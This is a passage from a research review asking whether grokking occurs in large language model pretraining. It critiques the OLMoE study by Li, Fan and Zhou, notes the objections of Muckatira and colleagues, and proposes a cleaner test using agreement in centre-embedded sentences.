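Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them settled at a low value, and benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right. They then matched groups of texts to groups of questions with similar content. Benchmark accuracy jumped well after the loss on the matched training texts had levelled off.

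This study comes closest to meeting the requirement that in-domain performance levels off first, but only for selected groups of text. The jump is also partly a product of the method, because grouping questions by when the model starts answering them correctly makes accuracy on each group jump at that point. The delay before the jump is more informative, and Li, Fan and Zhou found that it was longer for texts the model learned later.

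Muckatira and colleagues point out that OLMoE received extra fine-tuning before each benchmark measurement, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone caused the improvement. The benchmarks also cover mathematics, code and factual questions rather than syntax, so the result provides little evidence on whether the model learned hierarchical rules.

### Why the delay may not carry over

Natural text contains sentences that show which rule is correct, and adding such sentences to the artificial data removed the delay. If they have the same effect in natural text, models should learn many hierarchical rules early, which fits Pythia's rapid progress on agreement. A delay would be more likely for constructions where such sentences are extremely rare.

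Large models also see most of their text only about once, while the networks trained on artificial sentences made many passes through their data. This difference matters a lot for classic grokking, which starts with memorised examples, but it may matter less for structural grokking, which can begin after little more than one pass. Researchers could test this by generating new artificial sentences at every training step.

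Natural text has no clean split between familiar and novel structures, and this is the hardest difference from the artificial data to remove. On the artificial data, accuracy on familiar sentence types reaches 100%, so a later improvement is easy to distinguish from further learning of those types. A model trained on web text keeps learning new words and facts, so its overall loss can keep falling while its grammar changes. Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge that their unexposed examples aren't examples of unseen grammar, since the model may have been trained on other sentences that follow the same rule. Li, Fan and Zhou note that a model's loss can level off even on text it hasn't been trained on yet, which makes it hard to separate memorisation from generalisation.

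A fairer test would keep centre-embedded sentences in the training text only if they fit both agreement rules, for example because the subject and the intervening nouns are all singular or all plural, as in the artificial tense task. Researchers could then train the model well past the point where agreement on familiar sentence types stops improving, and check repeatedly which rule it follows when the nouns differ in number. None of these studies did this, so they leave open whether structural grokking can happen with natural text.
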